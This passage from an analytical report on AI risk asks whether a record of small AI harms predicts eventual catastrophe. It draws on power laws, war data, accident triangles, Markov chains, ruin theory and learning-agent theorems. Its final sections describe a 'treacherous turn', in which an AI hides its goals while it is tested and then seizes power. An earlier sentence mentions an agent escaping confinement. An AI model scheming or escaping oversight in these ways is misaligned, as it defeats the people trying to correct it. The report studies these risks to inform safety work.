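Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the estimated exponent. Clauset and colleagues give the standard error of that estimate as roughly $a/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of events. With 100 harms and an estimate of 1, the standard error is 0.1. The median wait in the example above is about 14,500 years if the true exponent is 0.9 and about 230,000 years if it is 1.1. Two standard errors either way give a range of 3,600 to 915,000 years. Researchers would need data on four times as many harms to halve the standard error.

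Even this range depends on a power law holding all the way from the smallest harm to the threshold. Clauset and colleagues point out that few real phenomena follow a power law at every size, and more often only events above some minimum do. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, notes that choosing this minimum takes judgement and is sometimes imprecise. Data on harms below the minimum are the easiest to collect, but they give no direct information about the exponent.

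The data also may not follow a power law at all. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that others had conjectured to follow one, and ruled it out for some. For the rest, they claimed only that the data were consistent with a power law.

A cap on the size of harms can be undetectable in the data. Suppose one harm occurs each month and their sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1. Fifty years would bring about 600 harms, with only a 0.6% chance that any would exceed 100,000 times the smallest. The record would therefore almost certainly look the same whether the law continued beyond that size or stopped there, but a catastrophe larger than that would eventually come only if the law continued.

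Insurers extrapolate anyway, because they have to set prices. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study cyber events that hit more than one organisation. They found over 150 "kittens", which cost less than \$1 billion each, and four "cats", which cost more. Events were five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size, which implies an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85. They calculated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in those years should happen about once every 206 years and cost \$100 billion to \$250 billion.

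This calculation assumes that kittens and cats come from the same distribution. Henderson and colleagues offer some support, since their data were consistent with a power law and all four cats were among the ten events with the most victims. (They counted victims because insurance payouts don't reflect the full economic loss.) But the data can't show whether the same distribution holds for events 100 times the size of the largest one recorded. One of the four cats was a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike. A state trying to cripple an enemy in wartime might cause losses of a quite different size, which can't be estimated from five years of claims for accidents and crime.

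*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends the same method to human extinction, and calls the extrapolation naive. It assumes one biological attack a year and an exponent of 0.5, so the share of attacks that kill more than five billion people is 0.000014. It also assumes that a tenth of those attacks lead to extinction, so the risk is about 1 in 700,000 a year. With an exponent of 0.6, the risk would be nine times smaller.

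### Two centuries of wars

Wars offer a much longer record than cyberattacks. Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that wars break out at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested this model on the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and found that it fits surprisingly well.

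A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.53 (1.53 in Clauset's convention, which adds one). A war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths, should happen about every 161 years on average, and there is a 43% chance of at least one in any century. Clauset's median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths was 1,339 years, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

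Multiplying the rate of wars by the share that are this large very nearly reproduces that last figure. The fitted curve puts about one war in 1,000 above a billion deaths, so with a war every 1.91 years, the median wait is about 1,325 years. For a war the size of the Second World War, the same calculation gives an average wait of about 220 years, not 161. The results probably differ because Clauset fitted many models to resampled versions of the data, and those with heavier tails raise the average rate.

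Nautilus also reported a 5% chance that the billion-death war would come in under 400 years and a 95% chance that it would come within 11,000. This range probably reflects uncertainty about the exponent. If the exponent is one standard error (0.07) lower, the median falls to about 580 years, and if it is one standard error higher, the median rises to about 3,000. Random timing alone can't explain the range, because at a constant rate a median of 1,339 years implies a 19% chance within 400 years.

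Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should treat such figures as predictions. They assume that the rules generating wars stay the same, and he thinks that can't have been true for all of human history, because a billion-death war would probably have happened already. The data also exclude civilian deaths and civil wars. A billion deaths is 60 times as many as the deadliest war in the record caused.

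It also takes a very long time to tell from the record whether the risk has changed. Between 1823 and 1939, a large war (one with at least 26,625 battle deaths) began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, one began every 12.8 years. This "long peace", which many scholars attribute to alliances, trade and democracy, could be luck. When Clauset simulated histories in which nothing had changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. He estimated that the pattern would have to last about another century before anyone could tell from the numbers alone that it was more than luck.

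Statisticians writing on a University of Oslo blog drew partly different conclusions from the same data. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, counted deaths relative to world population because they wanted to know how likely a random person is to die in a war. Clauset replies that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence seem to decline. The two measures suit different questions, and Clauset's is the relevant one for a severity threshold set as a number of deaths. Either way, two centuries of good data have not been enough to settle whether the largest wars are getting rarer, and records of harm by AI agents go back only a few years.

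*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* also concludes from Richardson's pattern that if a single curve describes small and catastrophic wars alike, there is no fundamental statistical difference between them. Small events could then help us learn about large ones. However, Clauset found that wars with fewer than 7,061 deaths depart slightly from the curve, possibly because a somewhat different process generates them.

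The answer also depends on the unit counted. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports that deadly events within a single conflict follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 in the convention used here. With that exponent, about 1 in 32,000 events is at least 1,000 times the minimum size. With the exponent for whole wars, the proportion is about 1 in 39. Someone who studied individual attacks and applied the result to wars would badly underestimate how often enormous wars happen. Researchers could make the same mistake with AI if they record single errors while the danger lies in long chains of events.

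### Do minor accidents predict fatal ones?

Workplace safety managers have argued over a version of this question for nearly a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed, based on tens of thousands of accident reports, that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

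Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers because his files no longer exist. Later ratios differ widely. In Britain in the mid-1990s, there were 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for every death. In confined spaces, such as tanks, there may be only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death.

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) asked whether minor accidents at a workplace predict later deaths there. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each permanently disabling injury at a mine was associated with 6.6 times the odds of a death there the following year, and each reported near miss with 8% higher odds.

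Much of this happened because larger mines have more accidents of every kind. Once Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of incident, a disabling injury raised the odds by 37% and a near miss by 2%. The injuries in between, which made up most of the record, had no detectable effect. When they sorted mines by how many working days the mines had lost to injuries, something like Heinrich's triangle reappeared. They concluded that preventing lesser incidents should prevent some deaths, but in no known proportion. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there a year later, again with significant caveats.

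This is decent evidence for a weak version of the triangle, that a mine with many accidents is probably more dangerous. It doesn't show that whatever causes the minor accidents also causes the deaths. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz, who was General Motors' global safety director in the late 1980s, recalls that the hazards that killed workers there were unrelated to the sprains and strains that filled the injury reports. He says senior managers' belief in the triangle was a "huge barrier" to getting them to see this.

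That is one manager's recollection, and the research is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found different causes for fatal and non-fatal accidents, and a study of British railways that found the same causes for both. In the oil and gas industry, deaths stopped falling for several years before 2010 even though minor accidents fell significantly.

The ratio can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose that each decade in a factory, wet floors cause 300 bruises and a faulty boiler causes one fatal explosion, a ratio of 300 to 1. If the managers lay non-slip flooring that prevents nine in ten bruises, the ratio falls to 30 to 1, but the boiler is as likely to explode as before.

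### Small AI harms as evidence

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) builds this kind of separation into a model of AI losses. Its example is a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods. Most outcomes come from an ordinary distribution, which analysts can estimate from older machines. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, an outcome comes instead from a separate heavy-tailed distribution. Until there are enough data, experts have to judge both $\varepsilon$ and how heavy the tail is.

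Suppose such robots cause 1,000 ordinary losses a year, all below the severity threshold, and one loss from the heavy-tailed process every fifty years. Studying the ordinary losses would reveal nothing about how large the rare one might be. If engineers then reduced the ordinary losses to 100 a year, $r$ would fall to about a tenth of its previous value, but $s$ would rise about tenfold, and the rate of catastrophe would stay the same.

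The separate process can come from the same machine. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyses systems with a critical threshold, near which a random fluctuation can cause a sudden, large change. Under some conditions, the resulting damage is heavy-tailed. This is a mathematical result, and the paper acknowledges that there is little data on AI risk. But if some AI systems work this way, their small failures below the threshold might give little warning of what happens above it.

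*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that incidents seem to be falling relative to how much people use AI, while the largest losses seem to be rising. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2026 a growing number of lawsuits were over deaths. A handful of court cases is too few to estimate an exponent, and the losses may be growing because people are using AI for more serious things. Still, the risk of catastrophe can rise while the incident rate falls.

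The rate of small AI harms is therefore evidence about catastrophe only to the extent that the same process produces both, and only if the exponent is roughly right. Researchers can get better evidence by choosing carefully which small events to count. About three-quarters of the near misses in the mining data were falls of rock from a roof or a working face. They injured nobody, but the same rock could easily have killed someone standing underneath. Yorio and Moore speculate that this is why near misses predicted deaths when ordinary injuries didn't. Similarly, an AI agent that breaks out of its confinement and does no damage would add almost nothing to a count of losses, but it is much better evidence about the risk of losing control of a more powerful system than any number of cases of AI systems inventing refund policies.

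## What changes if some harms can be repaired?

The severity of many harms depends on what people do afterward, but multiplying the rate of harms by the share that are catastrophic treats every harm as finished the moment it happens. If an AI system shuts down a power grid, the damage depends heavily on whether engineers can restart the grid before hospitals run out of generator fuel. Recovery means returning from a damaged condition to one from which people can make further corrections. Without good repair work, a harm that could have stayed small can become permanent.

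### A model with three states

Suppose the world is in one of three states: normal, damaged or lost. In each normal year, there is a 10% chance that an AI system does enough harm to leave the world damaged. Within a year, either people repair the damage and the world returns to normal, or the damage becomes permanent and the world is lost. "Lost" is an absorbing state, which the world can enter but never leave. Here it means an existential catastrophe, but a company that runs a single AI agent could use the same model with bankruptcy as the lost state.

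If damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming loss, the average wait is 10 years for the first harm and 11,000 years for loss. Loss takes that long because each cycle of harm and repair lasts 11 years on average, 10 of them normal and one damaged, and it takes an average of 1,000 cycles to reach loss.

| Chance that damage becomes loss | Average wait for first harm | Average wait for loss | Chance of loss within a century |
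|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 11,000 years | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 years | 1,100 years | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 years | 110 years | 60% |
| Certain | 10 years | 11 years | 99.997% |

The LessWrong poster's calculation, in which the first failure means extinction, belongs in the bottom row. Yampolskiy and LeCun could agree on the 10% and still differ by a factor of a thousand on the time until loss, because they disagree about recovery.

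A run of successful repairs is only modest evidence about which row of the table describes the world. The chance of twenty repairs in a row is 98% if damage becomes loss 1 time in 1,000, and still 12% if it does so 1 time in 10. In this model, twenty repairs would also take about 220 years.

The speed of repair matters as well. Suppose each damaged year brings a 20% chance of repair and a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss. The world then spends about five years damaged after each harm, and the average wait for loss falls from 11,000 years to about 3,000. Harms are slightly less frequent because the world spends less time in the normal state, but each one leaves it exposed to loss for longer.

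### What the argument gets right

A model is a Markov chain if the probabilities for next year's state depend only on this year's state. If the chain can get from every state to an absorbing state, it is an absorbing Markov chain. With finitely many states and fixed probabilities, such a chain is certain to reach an absorbing state eventually.

The proof reuses the argument from repeated chance. In the 1-in-1,000 version of the model, a normal world can become damaged this year and lost the next, with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. A damaged world can be lost sooner. So whatever state the world is in, the chance of loss within two years is at least 1 in 10,000. The chance of avoiding loss for $k$ successive two-year periods is therefore at most $0.9999^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. The same reasoning works for any finite number of states, with a longer period if the shortest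 route to loss takes more steps.

The argument that catastrophe is certain in the end therefore holds in every model of this kind. Better repair only delays the loss. If people cut the chance that damage becomes loss to one in a billion, the average wait rises to 11 billion years, but the long-run probability of loss is still 100%. No single harm has to be catastrophic when it happens, because an ordinary harm and a failed repair are enough.

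The theorem requires that loss can be reached from every state. Suppose the world also has a 1% chance each normal year of entering a fourth state, "secure", which is also absorbing and in which AI can never again cause an existential catastrophe. If damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming loss, the world has about a 1% chance of being lost before it becomes secure, because only about ten harms happen on average before then. If damage has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming loss, the chance of being lost first is 50%. In both cases the world is certain to end up either lost or secure, but neither outcome is certain.

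People who think humanity is living through a temporary time of perils believe in something like the secure state. Yampolskiy denies that it exists. Absorbing chains can't settle that dispute, because a modeller has to assume from the start whether there is a secure state.

### When each repair makes the next one easier

The other requirement is that the probabilities stay fixed, which rules out learning. After a bad accident, people often redesign the equipment, write new rules and practise their response, so the next accident of the same kind may be easier to contain.

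Suppose the chance that damage becomes loss starts at 10% and halves after each repaired harm, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The probability of never reaching loss is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \cdots \approx 0.81,$$

so the chance of ever reaching loss is about 19%. More than half of that comes from the very first harm. Harms keep happening every 11 years or so for as long as the world avoids loss, which means that the probability of eventual harm is 100% and the probability of eventual loss is 19%, in the same model.

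The theorem doesn't apply here because the model has infinitely many states. The current chance of loss depends on how many harms people have already repaired, and that number can grow without limit. The chances of loss have a finite sum, which is the condition that kept repeated failure from becoming certain.

This result depends on people continuing to learn from repairs. If they stop learning after ten repairs, the chance that damage becomes loss stays at about 1 in 10,000, and loss is again certain eventually, though the average wait is then over 110,000 years.

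The risk of losing the world could also grow with each harm, because repairs use up money, trust or spare equipment, or because the AI systems get more powerful between harms. If the risk starts at only 1 in 1,000 but doubles each time, the world has a 72% chance of being lost by the tenth harm, which would come after about 110 years on average, and it can't survive the eleventh. This outlook is far worse than in the halving example, even though the starting risk is a hundred times lower. In the long run, whether people are getting better at repair matters much more than how good they are at it now.

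### Gamblers and insurers

Mathematicians have studied a similar problem, gambler's ruin, since the 1650s. A gambler with a limited number of coins bets them one at a time against an opponent who can never run out. If the odds are even or worse, the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. If the odds favour the gambler even slightly, ruin is possible but not certain.

A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the chance of winning a bet and $r$ the chance that the gambler's fortune ever falls one coin below its present level. The gambler can lose the next bet, which does it at once, or win it and then have to fall by two coins, so

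$$r = (1-p) + p\,r^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, $r=1$ and $r=(1-p)/p$. If $p$ is one half or less, the correct solution is $r=1$. If $p$ is more than one half, the fortune tends to rise and the correct solution is $r=(1-p)/p$, which is below one. Going broke from $k$ coins means falling by one coin $k$ times, so the probability of going broke is $r^k$.

With a 51% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who starts with 10 coins has a 67% chance of eventually going broke, but one who starts with 100 coins has only a 1.8% chance. Both will lose nearly half their bets for as long as they play. The gamblers who never go broke survive because their fortunes grow, so it takes a longer and longer losing streak to ruin them.

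The gambler has a chance of avoiding ruin forever only if the fortune can grow without limit. If the gambler with 100 coins spends every coin above 100 as soon as it comes in, the number of possible fortunes is finite, so ruin is certain again, after about 63,000 bets on average.

The Cramér–Lundberg model applies the same idea to an insurance company. The company starts with reserves $u$, takes in premiums at a steady rate $c$ and pays claims that arrive at random. Its reserves at time $t$, as *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) sets them out, are

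$$R_t = u + ct - (Z_1 + Z_2 + \cdots + Z_{N_t}),$$

where $N_t$ is the number of claims so far and $Z_k$ is the size of claim number $k$. Ruin happens the first time the reserves drop below zero. If claims arrive at an average rate $\lambda$ and have an average size $m$, the company pays out $\lambda m$ a year on average. Premiums have to exceed that amount, because otherwise, in the words of *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019), "eventual ruin is certain". Breaking even is not enough. Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys (2023), in *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition*, give a simplified proof that a company whose premiums exactly match its average claims can't avoid ruin, apart from trivial cases in which nothing is random.

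If premiums exceed average claims, the probability of eventual ruin is below one, even though the claims never stop. An exact formula gives this probability when claim sizes follow an exponential distribution. With premiums 10% above average claims, a company that starts with no reserves has a 91% chance of eventual ruin. Starting with reserves of ten times the average claim reduces the chance to 37%, and starting with fifty times reduces it to 1%.

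One could apply this to AI by treating harms as claims and society's ability to absorb them as reserves, which would include spare equipment, working institutions and people who know how to run things without the AI. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) studies insurers that can survive for a while with negative reserves, for instance by borrowing. This makes the parallel with the three-state model closer, because negative reserves would correspond to the damaged state.

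The analogy shows that endless harm doesn't guarantee ruin, but also that some conditions could make ruin certain. One is a heavy tail. If claim sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less and no cap, the average claim is infinite and no premium is high enough. Clauset's estimate for wars was about 0.53, and the exponents that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events were also below 1. Real harms have a cap, so their average is finite, but the cap doesn't protect humanity if a harm that large would already be ruin.

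Losses may also grow along with the reserves. *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments* (2010) studies an insurer that puts its reserves into a risky asset with expected growth rate $a$ and volatility $\sigma$. If $2a/\sigma^2$ is 1 or less, ruin is certain however much money the company starts with. An asset with expected growth of 8% a year and volatility of 40% is exactly at this threshold. Its average value keeps rising, but only because of a few enormous gains, and the typical investor gains nothing. Yampolskiy says that damage is proportionate to capability, which resembles this case more than that of an ordinary insurer, whose claims stay the same size as the company gets richer. If AI makes society wealthier and possible harms proportionally larger, growth in average wealth doesn't show that society is getting safer.

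These models also describe ruin that leaves others to carry on, which the ruin of humanity would not. When a gambler goes broke, the casino stays open, and the customers of a failed insurer can go to another one.

### Agents that try everything

So far, this report has treated harms as simply arriving at some rate. But an AI agent that learns by trial and error causes some harms by experimenting, which is usually how a reinforcement learner finds out which actions earn it reward. Most theory about such agents assumes that they can get from any state to any other, so there are no absorbing states and they can make up for every mistake.

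Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption. They considered agents that are asymptotically optimal, which means that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap with no way out still counts as optimal, because nothing it could do from there would be any better.

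They proved that such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability one, provided that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that would bring the agent close to the maximum reward for ever. By "incapacitated" they mean that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with more than some fixed minimum probability. They count this as a serious loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person some power to do fatal harm.

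The main step in the proof is showing that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a certain button a hundred times and will never press it again. One possible environment is exactly like the real one except that the 101st press brings maximum reward for ever. The agent's observations don't rule out this environment, and they never will if it doesn't press the button again. In that environment, its rewards would stay well below the best available, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to press the button again, and the same reasoning applies after every later press. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from single actions to any computable sequence of actions that the agent keeps having the chance to carry out.

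If one of those sequences has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time it is tried, repeating it forever makes destruction certain. The argument from repeated chance has no gap here, because the agent must repeat the dangerous experiment forever to meet its own standard of success, and the definition of an opportunity keeps $\varepsilon$ from shrinking.

One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful, but he thought it unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

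An agent can avoid this by giving up on that kind of optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 after that. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this date never comes. Trying the risky action once at the beginning raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% confident that the date will never come, and another try would have an expected value below 0.46, so it stops trying.

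The title is about the ruin of the agent, but the theorem covers any event definable in terms of the agent's actions and observations. Human extinction could be such an event. An asymptotically optimal agent would then eventually cause human extinction unless it stopped getting real opportunities to do so. The end of those opportunities could be good news for humanity, since it could happen because people permanently took away the agent's access to anything that dangerous.

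This theorem is the closest the technical literature comes to proving the eventual-catastrophe argument, but it assumes much more than that the system has a flaw. The agent has to explore without end and keep getting opportunities to cause the disaster. The asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss are also idealisations that nobody could run in full, because they weigh every environment a computer could simulate. The theorem is a strong reason not to build a powerful agent that experiments for ever on its own initiative, but it doesn't cover a system that stops experimenting, even a badly flawed one.

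### Agents that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human expert. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. But the mentor has to be trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may be unable to recognise that some sequences of actions are very dangerous, and may avoid them only because they are too complex or unfamiliar to think of.

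A group at the University of California, Berkeley has since looked for guarantees about irreparable errors that don't depend on reasoning about every possible environment. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. In this report's terms, those are irreversible harms, and most are far too small to be catastrophes.

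In their model, an agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Let $\mu_t$ be its chance of getting through step $t$ without an irreparable error, given that it has made none so far. Its chance of getting through all $T$ steps is then the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T.$$

Most learning theory adds up rewards, so a good week can make up for a bad one. If rewards are multiplied instead, a single zero makes the whole product zero. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's "regret", the gap between its chance of avoiding an irreparable error and the mentor's. They want total regret to approach zero as tasks get longer, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of situations.

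Their discouraging first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help that rarely is almost certain to make an irreparable error, even if the mentor never would. To prove it, they divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section doesn't help with the others. The agent has to guess in nearly all of them. Each wrong guess carries only a tiny risk, but the risks add up. For example, suppose a task has a million steps, the situations are divided into 10,000 sections, the agent asks at most 100 questions, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent would guess wrong about half the time, and its chance of finishing the task without an irreparable error would be about 4 in a million.

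The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a standard algorithm could learn in a setting without irreparable harm. Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss that grows at most in proportion to the difference between them. Their agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks for help whenever a situation is too different from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. The total extra risk therefore approaches zero as tasks get longer, provided the agent adjusts its caution to the length of the task.

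*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world they can permanently change. In its example, one action leads to heaven forever and the other to hell, and an agent without help cannot tell which is which. Many earlier guarantees would still count an agent in hell as successful, for the same reason that a trapped agent can count as asymptotically optimal. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's whole history with the one its mentor would have had from the same starting point, so an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven has failed almost completely.

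A proof shows that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's and that the agent needs help less and less often. The proof splits the agent's shortfall into the reward lost by ending up in worse states than the mentor and the reward lost by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. An agent that reliably avoids irreparable errors keeps both losses small.

These are real counterexamples to the idea that a learning agent in a dangerous world is bound to do something irreparable, but they are a long way from practice. The agent has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to always knowing when it is out of its depth, and nobody knows how to build that. It may also need a great deal of help. The bound on the number of questions grows as

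$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a task of a million steps would need about 32,000 questions if one feature were enough and about 530,000 if it took ten. Real situations have far more than ten features.

The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is, because the theorem shows only that the agent will be nearly as good as the mentor at avoiding ruin. That ruin could be anyone's, from a patient's death to the end of humanity. Experienced surgeons are available to mentor an agent in surgery, but there may be nobody who could safely mentor a superintelligence making decisions that no human understands.

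*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round, it can follow the policy, at the risk of an unlimited loss, or abstain and receive zero. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, so no later success could make up for it. An agent that acts only when the situation isn't too unfamiliar can bring its average shortfall per round down to zero, if its situations keep coming from the same distribution.

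Caution stops working if everything is unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut compare a world in which acting is always good with one in which it is disastrous. An agent that can't tell them apart without acting has to either risk disaster or abstain for ever, whatever algorithm it uses. Abstaining can also be harmful, since a robot that stops halfway through an operation could kill the patient.

In the two Berkeley models with a mentor, the agent never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor's advice, so having accidents doesn't make it safer. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a future agent might learn from bad but survivable experiences, the way a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning, but their model leaves this out. The agent that Liaw and Plaut designed does learn from its losses, but it learns only when to do nothing. It sees roughly how well things went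 each time it acts, and it abstains where the evidence already shows that acting would do harm. In the three-state model, the chance of loss stayed at 19% because people got better at repairing damage. None of these proofs covers that kind of improvement, so they can't show how quickly the danger would fall as people repaired one AI harm after another, or whether it would fall at all.

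## Which further premises would carry the argument from harm to catastrophe?

The theorems about gamblers, insurers and exploring agents apply to some AI systems at most, so the general argument needs another premise to get from eventual harm to eventual catastrophe. Writers on AI risk have offered several. Damage may grow as systems become more capable. A scheming system may hold back until nobody can stop it. People may get only one try at running a dangerous system. A long series of repairable harms may wear down people's ability to repair them. Any of these premises, if true, would close much of the gap, but they describe very different situations, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

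### Damage that grows with capability

Yampolskiy remarks that damage is proportionate to capability. This could mean that only the worst possible harm grows with capability, or that every harm does, so that the kind of mistake that once wiped a laptop would now wipe a data centre.

In the earlier example of one harm a month, with an exponent of 1 and a threshold a million times the smallest harm, the median wait for a catastrophe was about 58,000 years. Suppose the harms also have a cap, which starts at 1,000 times the smallest harm and doubles every year. A catastrophe becomes possible after ten years, when the cap passes the threshold, but the median wait from then on is still at least that long.

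If the size of every harm doubles each year, the threshold gets closer to the ordinary harms each year. In year $n$, the expected number of catastrophes is $12 \times 2^{n-1}/10^6$, and over the first $N$ years it adds up to

$$\frac{12\,(2^N-1)}{10^6}.$$

The chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% when this total reaches 0.69, which happens after about 16 years.

| Exponent of the power law | Median wait, harms stay the same size | Median wait, harms double in size each year |
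|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 years | 9 years |
| 1 | 58,000 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 58 billion years | 18.5 years |

The exponent is very hard to estimate, but with growth this fast it changes the wait by only a factor of two, compared with a factor of a billion without growth. So the argument from harm to catastrophe depends specifically on the premise that harms of every size grow with capability, and that they grow faster than people's ability to limit them.

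The chance of a catastrophe would also stay low for years and then rise quickly. With an exponent of 1, it is 1.2% after ten years and 96% after eighteen. But the typical harm would be 32 times larger after five years, and that growth would be easy to see in the records even at one harm a month. This makes the premise much easier to test than a claim about the far end of the tail.

Defences and repair may grow too, which is the main reason to doubt the premise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, argues that people should try to keep the world strong enough that no single AI agent could take over if it tried. That would mean spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology. The calculation depends only on net growth in the size of harms. If defences hold that growth to 10% a year, the median wait is about 91 years. If they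 cancel it exactly, the median wait is again 58,000 years. If they improve so fast that the net size of harms falls by 10% a year, the chance of a catastrophe over all future time is about 0.01%, and the claim of eventual catastrophe is false.

The best defence against a powerful AI system may be another one. Carlsmith points out that it might take a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker, and an army of AI systems to hold off another. Even if no single system could then take over, the systems might be able to do so together. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, scorns plans to have superintelligences keep one another in check. He thinks they would be clever enough to strike a bargain that left humans out, and compares the plan to hoping that several poisons will cancel out.

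That reply doesn't hold in general, because a defence doesn't have to be an agent with goals of its own. Carlsmith mentions software tools whose properties people can verify, AI systems that don't act as agents, and limits on the channels through which agents could coordinate. He still expects defence without powerful AI agents to be hard. The more people rely on such agents, the less a growing defence budget indicates safety, because the defending agents could have the same flaw as the agents they are meant to stop.

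### Systems that wait

Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a scenario in which an AI system causes no series of small harms before it attacks. Its developers test it in a closed environment, where it cooperates and behaves better as it gets smarter. They reasonably take this as a sign of safety and release it. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it attacks without warning.

The premise has three parts. The flawed system wants something that it could get more of by disempowering people. It understands that people would retrain it or switch it off if it revealed this too early. It therefore does nothing noticeably harmful until it can do something irreversible. If all three hold, the system's first harm is an existential catastrophe, with no smaller harms before it to extrapolate from or repair. For this system, $P(H_t)$ and $P(X_t)$ are therefore equal.

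Assuming that the system attacks only when it can win closes the gap between harm and catastrophe, but it also makes eventual harm less certain. An ordinary flawed system will probably do something bad if it runs for long enough, but one that waits for a winning opportunity might run harmlessly forever if people never give it one. Eventual catastrophe therefore also requires the system to keep gaining power, either by its own efforts or because people keep giving it more.

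The more common objection is that only a particular kind of flaw would lead to catastrophe. A system that is slightly too polite, for example, is flawed but has no reason to seize power. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter distinguished systems that scheme to seize power from systems that cheat at their tasks or flail about in unfamiliar situations. The commenter thought only the schemers would make an alignment failure existential, so the argument depends heavily on what share of failures involve scheming.

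Yudkowsky replies that scheming is not a rare flaw in very capable systems. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. Systems with very different goals would therefore have the same reason to remove people from control, and to hide this intention until they were nearly certain to win. The argument is plausible for systems that pursue a large goal over a long period, but it doesn't extend to every flaw, and nobody knows how often training produces such goals.

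A low share of schemers would be little reassurance if people kept building new systems. If one flawed system in a hundred is a schemer, and each case is independent, a group of 69 flawed systems has an even chance of including at least one schemer. The real chance is probably lower, because developers reuse data and methods and so the cases probably aren't independent.

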